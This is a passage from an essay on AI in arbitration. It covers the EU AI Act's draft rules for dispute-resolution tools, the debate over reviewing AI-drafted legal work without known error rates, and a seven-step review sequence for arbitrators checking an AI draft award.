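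One exemption in the draft favours adjudicators who decide before using AI. A tool can escape the high-risk category if it checks, after the adjudicator has drafted a decision, whether she has overlooked anything in the file, but not if it writes the decision for her. The legal consequences for the supplier could therefore be very different even with the same arbitrator and the same case, depending on whether she or the AI writes the first version.

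The draft also treats arbitral institutions as dispute-resolution bodies. Sixteen institutions objected in a joint letter, *Targeted consultation on the draft Commission Guidelines* (SCC Arbitration Institute, 2026). They argue that institutions only administer cases, so the duties should apply to AI that a tribunal uses to decide, not to AI that an institution uses for administration. The signatories include the American Arbitration Association's international division. Its AI Arbitrator drafts rulings for a human arbitrator, so the system would count as high-risk even under the letter's test if the Act applied to it. It is unclear whether the Act does, because it covers output "used in the Union" and the draft does not specify whether that means the place of arbitration, the arbitrator's home or the country of enforcement.

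None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for dispute resolution.

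### Review without error rates

Williams objects that rules of this kind demand careful review even though evidence is missing on how often legal AI tools fail, how serious the failures are and how easily reviewers can detect them. Frequency alone does not show which errors need the most attention. If, for example, 5 in 100 drafts contain an invented case and reviewers catch 95% of those, an invented case survives in about one draft in 400. If 4 in 100 omit a controlling case and reviewers catch only 20% of those, the omission survives in about one draft in 31. A reviewer would need the catch rates to know that the omission, though rarer, deserves more attention.

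Studies of legal AI have measured only the first of these quantities, for particular tools at particular times. One found that commercial research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries, but suppliers have since replaced or updated those products. According to Williams, legal institutions substitute procedures such as training, checklists, written policies and certificates of review for the missing measurements. They also leave measurement to those least able to do it. A New York bar report advises legal aid organizations to track their own error rates, and a state judge improvised tests of a chatbot during a case.

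Williams contrasts this with software that sorts documents for disclosure in a lawsuit. Lawyers can label a sample, calculate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and report that figure to the court. Courts have accepted such software on this basis for more than a decade. A draft award is harder to score because it is a single text and lawyers may disagree about the right answer.

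One reply is that duties of care have always worked without error rates. A partner who signs an associate's brief does not know how often the associate misreads cases, but courts still ask whether she acted reasonably, and they develop that standard case by case. Part 161 reflects this view in stating that the duties of people who submit papers already apply "regardless of whether AI tools were used". Some of the most important checks do not need statistics either. A lawyer should confirm that a case exists whether her tool invents one citation in ten or one in ten thousand. One of Williams's own examples supports this reply. In a Mississippi case, a lawyer filed invented authorities even though the law firm's policy required independent verification. Better data on error rates would probably not have helped, because the lawyer skipped an easy check that the policy already required.

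The reply is weaker where the rules allow less than a full review. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying" on a tool. A partner has such a basis for relying on an associate because she has seen clients, opponents and courts correct the associate's work, and she can ask how the associate reached a conclusion. A new model has no such history, and its prose is as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. Developing the rules case by case also requires courts to see the mistakes, and they rarely see those made in arbitration.

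Error rates also matter for under-reliance, which none of these rules directly addresses. A New York task force has raised the possibility of a duty to use AI, which would make sense only with evidence that lawyers do better with a given tool than without it. The most defensible position is that tribunals should carry out the basic checks now and should not skip the expensive ones until someone has measured the effects of skipping them.

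### A review sequence for a tribunal

The following sequence is for an arbitrator who receives a complete AI draft. The last column shows whether each step has been tested in experiments or is based on arithmetic or professional judgment. None of the experiments tested arbitrators reviewing awards.

| Step | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the submissions and write a short provisional ruling on each decisive issue | Gives her a view to compare with the draft | Experiments: less over-reliance in some, no benefit in others, and possibly more under-reliance |
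| 2. Read the draft and, wherever it differs from her view, write the best argument for each side | Stops her from dismissing the draft or giving way too quickly | Experiments on evidence for and against are mixed; writing the arguments herself is judgment |
| 3. Where they agree, open the decisive document anyway | Catches errors that she shares with the draft | Experiments show that people read less when they agree; the remedy is judgment |
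| 4. Confirm that every authority exists, and read those on which the outcome depends | Catches invented and misread cases | Arithmetic and judgment |
| 5. Compare the draft's issues and authorities with both sides' submissions, then run a short search | Looks for omissions | Judgment |
| 6. Recalculate dates and sums with a program, and check the figures that go into it | Separates errors of calculation from errors of fact | Experiments on tax calculations; checking the figures is judgment |
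| 7. Give a reason for each ruling she changes, as well as for each decisive ruling she keeps | Guards against needless changes and passive acceptance | Judgment |

The arbitrator has to record her provisional rulings before she opens the system's analysis, and software could enforce this by withholding the analysis until she has entered them. Her notes would be part of the tribunal's secret deliberations, so they would mainly be useful to her. She should be willing to discard these rulings and change her mind if the analysis points to a clause she had missed.

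A three-member tribunal can add a stronger check by having one member decide the main issues without seeing the draft at all. Her colleagues can then compare the draft with her independent analysis, including any authority that she found and the system did not. This would take many hours of an arbitrator's time, so it is probably worth doing only when the sum at stake is large or the draft depends on a point that the parties barely argued.
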